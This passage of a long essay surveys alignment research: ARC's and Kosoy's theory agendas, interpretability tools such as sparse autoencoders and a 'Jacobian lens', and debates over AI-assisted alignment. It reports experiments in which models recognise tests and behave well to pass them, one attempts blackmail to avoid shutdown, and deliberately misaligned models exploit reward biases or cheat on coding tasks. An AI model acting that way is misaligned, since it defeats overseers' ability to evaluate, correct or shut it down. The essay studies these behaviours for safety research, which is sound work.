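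In an exchange on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic argued that an estimator with limited capacity can explain only some facts about a network. Scheming may not affect training performance at all, so the estimator might leave it out. The critic didn't see how ARC could ensure that scheming was explained without wasting capacity on irrelevant facts. Someone who had recently returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, but that the critic might not find them comforting.

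In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and became its director again in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He considers it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but he puts the odds at less than even that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within six to twelve months.

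### A theory of learning agents

Vanessa Kosoy wants to be able to prove that an AI design is aligned, given clearly stated assumptions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she compares this to cryptography, where a proof of security won't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. People would still have to check that the assumptions hold for the real system, but the proof would give them a short list to check instead of a long chain of doubtful steps.

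She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simple ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it has no guarantee of doing well in any particular world. Learning theorists express such guarantees through regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the right strategy from the beginning. A good learner's average regret shrinks towards zero.

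Some worlds make this impossible. If one door leads to permanent reward and another to permanent misery, and nothing indicates which is which, any agent may choose wrongly, and it can't learn from the mistake. Kosoy calls such irreversible choices traps. Even a world without traps can be very slow to learn. A 30-digit binary password is only 30 bits of information, but an agent that can only guess will need about half a billion attempts on average. Sensible guarantees therefore have to allow for worlds in which a small amount of missing information takes a very long time to get.

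Another difficulty is that any real agent is much smaller than the world around it, so the full truth is usually not among the hypotheses it can consider. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Kosoy presented her best-known idea, infra-Bayesianism, as a framework for this problem. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might be observed. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some matters open by allowing a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set.

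Suppose an agent can bet on or skip each bit in a stream of 100, winning £1 for a correct guess and losing £1 for a wrong one. Every second bit is 0, and the rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent needs a theory of the whole stream, and every theory it can hold is wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "every second bit is 0, and the others could be anything". It bets on the 50 predictable bits, skips the others, and is sure of £50.

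In 2025 CORAL, Kosoy's research group, extended a general theory of regret to agents of this kind. The group's announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, says that the guarantees are slightly looser than the ordinary ones. The algorithm behind the proof forms its beliefs in much the same way as Garrabrant induction, and this overlap between two different programmes is mild evidence that both had found something real.

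Theorems about regret are still a long way from a safe AI. Kosoy has a candidate design, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn a user's values and act on them, but she calls it hypothetical. She also needs algorithms fast enough to use. People learn quickly partly because they can recombine parts of what they already know, and she wants a theory of how a machine could do the same. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* she says that her attempts to get efficient algorithms of this sort from one promising framework "haven't produced much so far", and that she is more hopeful about other approaches.

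Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time. Most of the work was still to be done. She has also guessed that a pretty good theory of deep learning is more likely than not within a decade, though that would be only part of what alignment requires.

### A very small field

The newest count of the field, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), found about 620 full-time equivalents at organisations working on technical AI safety as of September 2025. Eight of them were in agent foundations (five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal) and another four were at ARC, which makes 12 theorists, or about 2% of the total. McAleese also lists ten people in agent foundations at MIRI, but marks that work as having closed in 2024.

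McAleese's count omits Wentworth, and a commenter pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. The figure for ARC is probably out of date, since ARC expects to grow rapidly. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on Wentworth's topic. Adding all ten to McAleese's 12 would give only 22. By comparison, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models by training them and checking the results.

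Lack of money is part of the reason. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors to fund a third researcher at CORAL, which had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, but the request raised nothing. Suitable people may also be hard to find. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, says that an applicant's fit for Abram Demski's theory group is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone excellent at one with almost none of the other could still be an acceptable fit, but a philosopher with hardly any mathematics would probably struggle with proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are useful.

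### Could experiment do the job instead?

Deep learning has advanced mainly by experiment. Researchers found that bigger networks trained on more data improved in a fairly predictable way, and they still can't fully explain why. Many people who train and adjust models expect alignment to advance the same way. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind that expectation, including that progress will be mostly smooth, that alignment is easier than the dangerous capabilities, and that a model's first attempt to deceive people will fail.

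In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth answers that engineering by trial and error tends to work well only where a solid theory has already narrowed down what to try. History supports this less clearly than he suggests. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and engineers improved steam engines enormously before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824, though many boilers exploded in the process.

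In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that without a theory it's hard to know whether an experimental result will still hold for a larger system or a different design. She doesn't deny that experiments are useful. Theory and experiment together can support such predictions even when the theory is too weak to support them alone. This is a good argument for having some theory, but it doesn't show that alignment needs a complete mathematical theory of agents. A rough theory developed from many experiments might be enough.

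Christiano concedes more to the experimenters than either of them does. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at only 20–30%. On that view, there is a 70–80% chance that developers could in principle reach that point without ARC's theory, though they might still fail by using the methods badly. He also thinks that most alignment work should aim at building scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods, which makes ARC a backup plan. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* thought even this was too generous to current methods, arguing that they are mostly ordinary reinforcement learning and don't align today's models.

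Christiano disagrees with the experimenters about waiting. He wouldn't bet that watching today's methods fail will show researchers how to fix them. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that tries to overthrow a government. As evidence, he cites his 2016 guess about what powerful AI would look like, which he made before transformers existed and thinks fits the systems of 2026. If that's right, theorists could have been working on the right kind of system for ten years already.

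### What is holding theory back?

Kosoy thinks progress is limited mainly by a shortage of researchers. She wrote her 2023 overview partly to dispute Soares's claim that alignment researchers can't usefully combine their efforts, and said her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. A later review under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, apparently hers, says there are still more such problems than researchers, so the number of competent researchers remains the bottleneck. She was trying to recruit, so her claim calls for some caution, but the group is clearly short of people, since it has only two and can't raise the money for a third.

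ARC's work on estimators can also be split among many researchers. Winer calls it "extremely parallelizable", since one academic could extend the method to transformers while another tries a different kind of computation. ARC has turned part of the problem into a public contest. A fair amount of this work can evidently be done in parallel, although Soares expected mathematical theory of this sort to be serial. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano wants to automate as much of their technical work as possible. That may ease the shortage of people, but it also moves ARC away from purely human-led research.

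More staff would help less with the steps that matter most. ARC can assign the problem of random networks to other researchers because it knows what a solution looks like, but it doesn't know that for trained networks. Wentworth doesn't know what his next useful result will be, so he can't divide up the search for it. Extra researchers could each try a different idea, which would improve the odds of finding one that works, but nobody can say by how much.

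The record therefore gives the "decades" premise only weak support. Theorists have worked on alignment for well over a decade without producing a method that anyone can apply to a frontier model, and Wentworth's forecast of a quick breakthrough looks wrong. But so few people have worked on theory that we can't tell from their slow progress how fast a large field would move. Even if 20 people had worked on it every year from 2013 to 2025, the total would be 260 person-years, about a quarter of the amount in Soares's toy model.

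The record also doesn't show that more people would be enough. For Wentworth and ARC, the main obstacle at the moment is that they have no workable approach to the next step, and more time would help mostly by giving them a chance to find one. ARC may learn within a year that its approach has failed, which would be useful, but its researchers would then need a new idea, and no one knows how long that would take.

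## How far has interpretability come?

Interpretability researchers study trained networks, so they can get results without first settling what a goal or a mind is, and they have produced far more results than the theorists. They can find some of the concepts a frontier model is using, swap one for another and watch the answer change to match. They still can't use these methods to certify that a model is safe.

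People could rely on interpretability for alignment only if it let them find out what a model is aiming for, including any aims it hides. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares questioning a model to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would then train the model further to correct these problems and scan it again.

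Finding a plan to deceive is definite evidence, but a clean scan is less conclusive because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that a highly reliable method might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Repeated scans make this standard harder to meet, since a developer who keeps retraining a model until the scan comes back clean may only be training it to evade the scan.

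### From neurons to circuits

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network updates the list. These numbers, called activations, hold the results of the model's computation so far. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. In image models some did, including a "car" neuron that responded more strongly when there were wheels underneath. But in language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

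Amodei explains this by superposition, meaning that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. The first fires alone for "dog", the second fires alone for "blue", and both fire for "Tuesday". Someone studying only the first neuron will find that it responds to both dogs and Tuesdays. This works because few concepts come up at the same time, though the model will occasionally confuse "Tuesday" with "dog" and "blue" occurring together.

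To untangle the concepts, researchers use a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and is trained to rebuild each activation from as few of them as possible. In the example, it would represent two firing neurons as "Tuesday", because that takes one pattern instead of two. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. To check that a feature does what its label suggests, researchers can increase its activation. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

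Next, researchers trace how features activate one another in chains called circuits. Here is their explanation of how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

1. The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature.
2. A circuit for "located within" uses the Dallas feature to activate a Texas feature.
3. Another circuit combines Texas with "capital" and activates Austin, which the model gives as its answer.

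This is a good explanation because researchers can test it. If it's right, replacing Texas with California at the second step should change the answer to Sacramento.

When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3%. If a person took one minute to label each feature, 30 million would take about 250 working years and a billion would take more than 8,000. Anthropic therefore uses an AI system to write many of the labels. The research is still human-led if people use these labels only for convenience, but if they rely on them to rule out deception, the AI is doing a decisive part of the research.

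### Do the features exist?

Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler tools in several tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe did better. To make one, researchers collect examples with and without the thing they are looking for and find the direction in the activations that best separates the two. This takes little compute, but they have to know in advance what to look for.

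Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help where concepts were especially hard to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they combined the autoencoders with simpler methods but found no combination that consistently beat the simpler methods alone.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations, but it would be odd to trust the method on real models, which are a harder problem, after it failed on the artificial data.

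Sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says they helped reveal a model's hidden goal and showed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The team thinks researchers who already have a clear question do better to build a dataset for it.

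The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations representing "this is a test", and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the single pair of prompts, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

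### Words the model is ready to say

The most impressive result of 2026 so far comes from a new and fairly simple method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to look inside Anthropic's models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

At each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect what the model wrote, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to filter out quirks of individual prompts, which produced one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix, then applying the model's own final step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such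 effects.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a known hidden step, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results for such a crude intervention, but at least three swaps in ten failed even though the questions were chosen to suit the method.

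The safety tests are more relevant to alignment. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant reading company emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for words about tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

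A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have recorded a perfect score. It's less clear how much of the change came from the model no longer recognising the test, because tampering with a network can have side effects. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, and its usual reason was that blackmail is wrong.

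Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in its training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to keep this secret. Their lens detected the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer ordinary questions, but never in a normal version of the model. An older and cruder lens detected neither word.

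The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". But these words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat and before it had practised any cheating. The lens may have detected an early inclination to cheat, or just lingering traces of the documents. People who already knew what was wrong with the model had also chosen which words to count, and an auditor with a new model wouldn't have that knowledge.

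The researchers also used their findings to change a model. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. Afterwards it behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score back to 0.22. This is decent evidence that the training worked by changing the concepts the model used while reasoning, and it may give developers a way to correct problems they find with interpretability tools.

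### What the methods miss

The Jacobian lens can read a part of the model's activations that accounts for at most 10% of their variation, but this part matters more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into the readable part and the rest. The readable part had 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept in the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

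The remainder matters for other tasks, though. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the readable concept "Spanish" with "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so some of the processing that produced the Spanish evidently didn't depend on anything the lens could read. Removing the ten strongest readable concepts at each step barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it badly damaged translation and multi-step reasoning.

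A bad habit that training had reinforced until it became automatic could bypass the lens in the same way. This is one reason the researchers don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring alignment. Another is that it can show only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. At some layers, they couldn't make sense of the words.

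Nobody has turned any of this into a percentage of behaviour explained, and the available figures measure different things. Perhaps the most discouraging comes from a commenter on Nanda's post, who said that explanations up to then covered at most 20–50% of what happened in the tiny parts of a model they addressed.

This came up because another commenter had suggested a clever way around having to prove that nothing is missing. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Someone pointed out in reply that a feature's label is never exactly right, so something harmful could survive in the part they thought they understood. The proposal would work much better with a stricter test of understanding, but researchers are a long way from 99.9% even by the looser one.

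### Forecasts and retreats

In his essay, published on 24 April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the scan. He hoped that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. That lead would be too short to close the gap unless powerful AI arrived later than those dates. At the time he thought nobody could stop AI progress, only steer it, but by July 2026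 he was backing tools to pace it.

As of October 2026, the 2027 target could still be met, but success will be hard to judge because nobody has defined "most model problems". Amodei thought it was too early for a law to require scans, since it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. His company's researchers now have a tool that finds some hidden problems cheaply, which is real progress, but they describe it as an incomplete addition to the auditor's toolkit. That probably falls short of reliably detecting most problems.

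Nanda replied to the essay within weeks. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but he had changed his mind. He argued that people who make that case rightly notice that a model can fake its behaviour, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and errors in the tools would prevent confident conclusions even if models never tried to disguise their thoughts. He wrote in his summary that he didn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring a superintelligence, "with interpretability or otherwise".

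He recommended combining many imperfect methods instead. If two tests each miss half of all scheming models, using both will miss only a quarter, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. If they always fail on the same models, the second test adds nothing. The blackmail experiment gives some reason to hope that interpretability and behavioural tests miss different problems, since interpretability exposed one that the behavioural test had missed.

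By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, and later decided that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. The team says complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach" because of superposition and because today's models reason at length and use outside tools. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate. The team now picks practical problems that it can test on present models, and tries the simplest methods first. It still sees the more ambitious work as one of several approaches worth trying.

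Nanda's pessimism has held up well so far. The failures of sparse autoencoders fit his argument, and Gurnee and colleagues claim much less than the view he was disputing. But their work also suggests that basic research into how models think can still be worthwhile. They found something other researchers hadn't, using mostly existing ideas.

### Where would the safety come from?

Some readers defended "Godzilla strategies," which use one AI to oversee another, by citing reliable machines with unreliable parts. Wentworth replied that engineers have an excellent theory of such machines. They can prove, for example, that a certain code will correct any single error and detect any two. People who want one AI to oversee another can't prove anything comparable about the errors the overseer will catch.

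One reader proposed using interpretability to build hundreds of weak safeguards, each designed to detect a different warning sign inside the network. Wentworth conceded that with good enough interpretability, a plan that sets one AI against another might have a decent chance. But he argued that people could then probably do the same things about as successfully without the second AI. In his view, the interpretability would provide nearly all of the safety, and the second AI might make the plan more fragile.

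A tool that revealed a model's aims almost perfectly would therefore seem to make either strategy workable, so advocates of both have the same reason to want one. With weaker tools, the overseeing AI has more to contribute. A lens that lists suspicious words for millions of conversations is of little use unless an AI reads the lists, because people can't read them all.

Wentworth's argument also leaves open who could build the strong version. Nanda thinks the only way to get high reliability is basically to have AI systems short of superintelligence do a huge amount of the research or take part in the monitoring. If he's right, people would need trustworthy AI assistance before they had the interpretability meant to make it trustworthy. They might get around this gradually, by using modest tools to check modestly capable AI systems that then build better tools, but that would be AI-assisted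 alignment rather than human-led alignment.

### More people or more years?

Interpretability work looks much easier to divide among many researchers than theory does. The field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025. Amodei wrote that the work on circuits had opened many directions at once, and that academics could do much of it without huge computing resources. New methods can also spread quickly. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the Jacobian lens to outsiders and reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

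Researchers in this field also find out sooner when they are wrong. A theorist may need years to learn that a concept was a dead end, whereas Google DeepMind's team limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a practical way to test its findings. The team says this kind of feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away.

Some steps still had to happen in order. Superposition delayed research on language models until researchers found that sparse autoencoders could partly untangle it, and only then could they trace circuits between features. Extra staff don't necessarily shorten such delays. Hundreds of people can also pursue the same disappointing idea at once, as many did with sparse autoencoders. The field's growth was a fairly good test of what more labour could achieve, and it produced many partial tools but didn't bring researchers close to complete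 understanding.

How much a slowdown would help therefore depends on what people want from interpretability. The past two years suggest that a few extra years would be valuable for developing better tools to catch misaligned models, and there is no particular reason to think this would take decades. But it's not clear that any amount of time would be enough to guarantee that a superintelligence has no hidden aims. Nanda suspected in his post that interpretability would never be truly reliable in human hands, however far the field progressed, though he called this a very strong statement and said he wasn't that confident in it. Wiblin summarises him less gloomily, as saying that the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI, which makes it sound as though a slowdown could solve the problem.

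## Why do some researchers expect AI-assisted alignment to fail?

Nanda suspects that reliable interpretability would need AI systems to do much of the research. If so, much depends on whether people can trust research done by AI. Pessimists have several reasons for thinking they can't, some much better than others.

### Plans that break at the first surprise

Wentworth's Godzilla comparison is about plans that leave nobody able to notice a failure and recover from it. He thought this problem extended beyond using one AI to oversee another to other AI-assisted plans. If two AIs debate a proposal in front of a human judge, the judge needs them to point out the proposal's flaws. If a roughly aligned AI designs a stronger one, people have no better test for the new AI than they had for the old one, since they would already have used any better test on the old one.

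He took the image from a comic essay in which the computer scientist James Mickens mocks the idea that software could correct hardware errors. The choice was unfortunate, because software does this all the time. One reader worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of storage products that do it. Another mentioned Hadoop, a system for handling very large amounts of data, which keeps three copies of everything in case one gets corrupted.

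Wentworth answers that engineers have a solid theory of such errors and alignment researchers have nothing like it. This is only partly convincing, because people used redundancy long before they had a theory of it. Medieval merchants entered every transaction twice, so that an accidental error in one entry would stop the books from balancing. But this worked because accidental errors are random, and a dishonest clerk could still falsify both entries.

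Another reader defended Wentworth by arguing that reliability engineering assumes failures are mostly random and independent. Storing a file on three disks keeps it safe because the disks rarely fail on the same day, but three copies of an AI have the same flaws and would tend to fail together. Using models from different companies should help, but it's hard to say how much because those companies use similar methods and much of the same data.

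Some critics made arguments that didn't depend on the AIs being reliable. One argued that weaker parties usually do better when stronger ones compete for their support, as voters do when politicians face rivals. A developer with the resources to run two copies of one AI could run two different AIs instead. The total power would be the same, but people could support whichever AI served them better. Wentworth replied that humanity's help makes almost no difference to Godzilla. He expected people to matter just as little once AIs were at or somewhat beyond human level, because an AI that can easily copy itself has such an advantage. His reply seems right for a superintelligence but much less certain for systems that still depend on people for electricity and chips.

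One commenter compared serious proposals to starting with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, whom people understand and trust, rather than with Godzilla. The policeman helps create a slightly more powerful policeman, who helps create the next. With luck, the process ends with a very powerful policeman who still does what people want. Otherwise, one of them may report that the next would be a monster and that he doesn't know how to prevent it.

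Wentworth joked that this adds a hundred levels of recursion to make absolutely sure that something goes wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed, a chain of ten steps has about a 90% chance of holding, while a chain of a hundred has about a 37% chance. The commenter suggested using many interlinked chains so that a single failure wouldn't matter. That would work well if failures were independent, but Wentworth's defender had questioned that assumption.

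### Safe AI may be too weak

Some researchers also worry that any AI capable enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper behind MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them means accepting more of the risk that alignment research is meant to remove.

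Their second argument is that early AGIs may be neither aligned nor controllable. An AI-assisted plan needs either an AI that really tries to help or a way to get useful work out of one that doesn't, and they think both are unlikely. They outline these arguments only briefly. They admit that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but still call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

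Whether AI-assisted alignment works depends on whether AI becomes able to solve alignment before it becomes able to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published an analysis of automated alignment research in 2025, expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best humans. Such an AI would probably have to do this research eventually, because it would want its successors to share its goals. A commenter countered that a million fast-thinking AGIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith granted that AI might pass through such a stage, but didn't treat it as the main case.

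Nate Soares thinks the danger comes from the research ability itself. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky reports Soares's view that there are deep reasons why training an AI to make real scientific advances, including advances in alignment, would be dangerous. A commenter explained one of these reasons. When good researchers get stuck, they ask why they wanted a result and whether they could get what they want another way. Suppose an AI is working on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct it or shut it down, and discovers that corrigibility as originally defined is impossible. If it asks the same question about its own task, it will answer according to its actual goals, which only roughly match the ones its developers intended, and the loopholes are likely to be exactly where the two sets of goals differ.

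The same commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares did. Carlsmith noted that such views imply strong predictions about how little science an AI can do before it starts scheming, so people can check them as AI systems do more research.

The best reply to the whole worry is that developers might limit an AI's aims without making it useless. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggests training an AI to write the code that a particular person would write, rather than whatever code best achieves some goal, which would leave it much less room for surprising behaviour. Developers might also build an AI whose aims cover only the next few hours, or one with a lot of knowledge about alignment but too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone. They could then combine limited AIs into teams. For example, a slow AI might consider hundreds of possibilities for each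 line of code while a faster one learned to imitate its choices.

Carlsmith similarly argues that alignment research can have a long-term goal even if not every AI contributing to it has one. A commenter objected that somebody still has to check that the pieces add up to a coherent plan. Carlsmith answered that a person can judge a long-term plan without pursuing its goal, and could do so for five minutes just to earn a piece of candy.

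This is a good reply, but it depends on developers choosing to stay within the limits. Karnofsky expects that AIs without such limits will eventually be more powerful, and that people in a competitive world will get more done with them. He also warns that an AI able to do alignment research might be just as able to make AI more powerful. His hopes therefore seem much more likely to come true if developers move cautiously than if they race.

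Limited AIs would also have to speed up alignment research a great deal. In a 2022 conversation, another researcher suggested to Wentworth that AIs too weak to be frightening might supply half of all productivity in the field. Wentworth said that this would only double the speed of research, and that people would either solve alignment or fall short by a factor of more than ten. The other researcher largely agreed, but thought AI might supply 90% or more of the productivity, which would make research at least ten times as fast.

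### Telling good research from bad

Even a capable AI with no hidden aims would be of little use if people couldn't tell whether its research was right. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which an expert can't convince a client that it's impossible to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment over to an AI would be in the client's position. The AI might produce work that looks right and hide the flaws in it, or each side might wrongly believe that the other had understood. He concludes that the main limit on outsourcing intellectual work is the client's ignorance.

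A reader replied that leaders successfully commission projects they couldn't carry out themselves, provided they can check the result. It hardly matters whether a person or an AI did the work if the check is reliable, and nobody should trust even a human solution without a reliable check.

Carlsmith's main contribution is to ask which alignment research people can check. He distinguishes three kinds by the methods available for evaluating them.

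| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Making a model cheat less often on coding tasks |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check proofs | Finding out whether good behaviour on easy problems carries over to harder ones |
| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense |

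Carlsmith uses "conceptual" for research that can't be checked by testing its predictions, so he wouldn't include Einstein's theory of relativity, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism, where they can disagree indefinitely. Alignment has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky has complained that people spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right, even though both of them were human and honest.

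Carlsmith proposes first automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate the rest. AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise other AIs, how their behaviour generalises, and how to read their internals. People would use the improved methods to decide when to trust an AI's conceptual work.

If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take new conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

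A commenter pointed out a weakness in the physics example. An AI that has learned to produce answers that look good to people will also do well at level 2, because people can still recognise the right answer there. It will fail only at level 3, where they can't.

Another critic argued that ordinary science is harder to check than Carlsmith suggests. The critic had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The critic attributed the discrepancy to a false assumption about what one of the experiments measured, and somebody has to think of that explanation before designing a test for it. Carlsmith replied that people could test the explanation once an AI had suggested it. The critic answered that this doesn't help with ideas the AI leaves out, because people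 can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have strong reasons to solve these problems of evaluation, because they want AI that can do biology and physics. Another commenter described how companies might avoid solving them. In this example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it for turning the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the billion, waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing, and then presses the reward button. This could work even if the owner can't judge any of the AI's business plans. It doesn't work for alignment, because people can't withhold the reward after an AI has taken over.

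*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same point in more general terms. A task is easier to automate if an AI can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust, but some alignment tasks may not allow this. Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. This is a serious concession because AI would then bring the deadline closer faster than it helped people meet it.

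### Mistakes without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI, give the most careful recent version of the evaluation argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a sequence of agents, the first of which isn't scheming. People use each agent to help gather evidence about the next, and combine that evidence into an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, they deploy that agent and repeat the process. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent ever sabotages the research.

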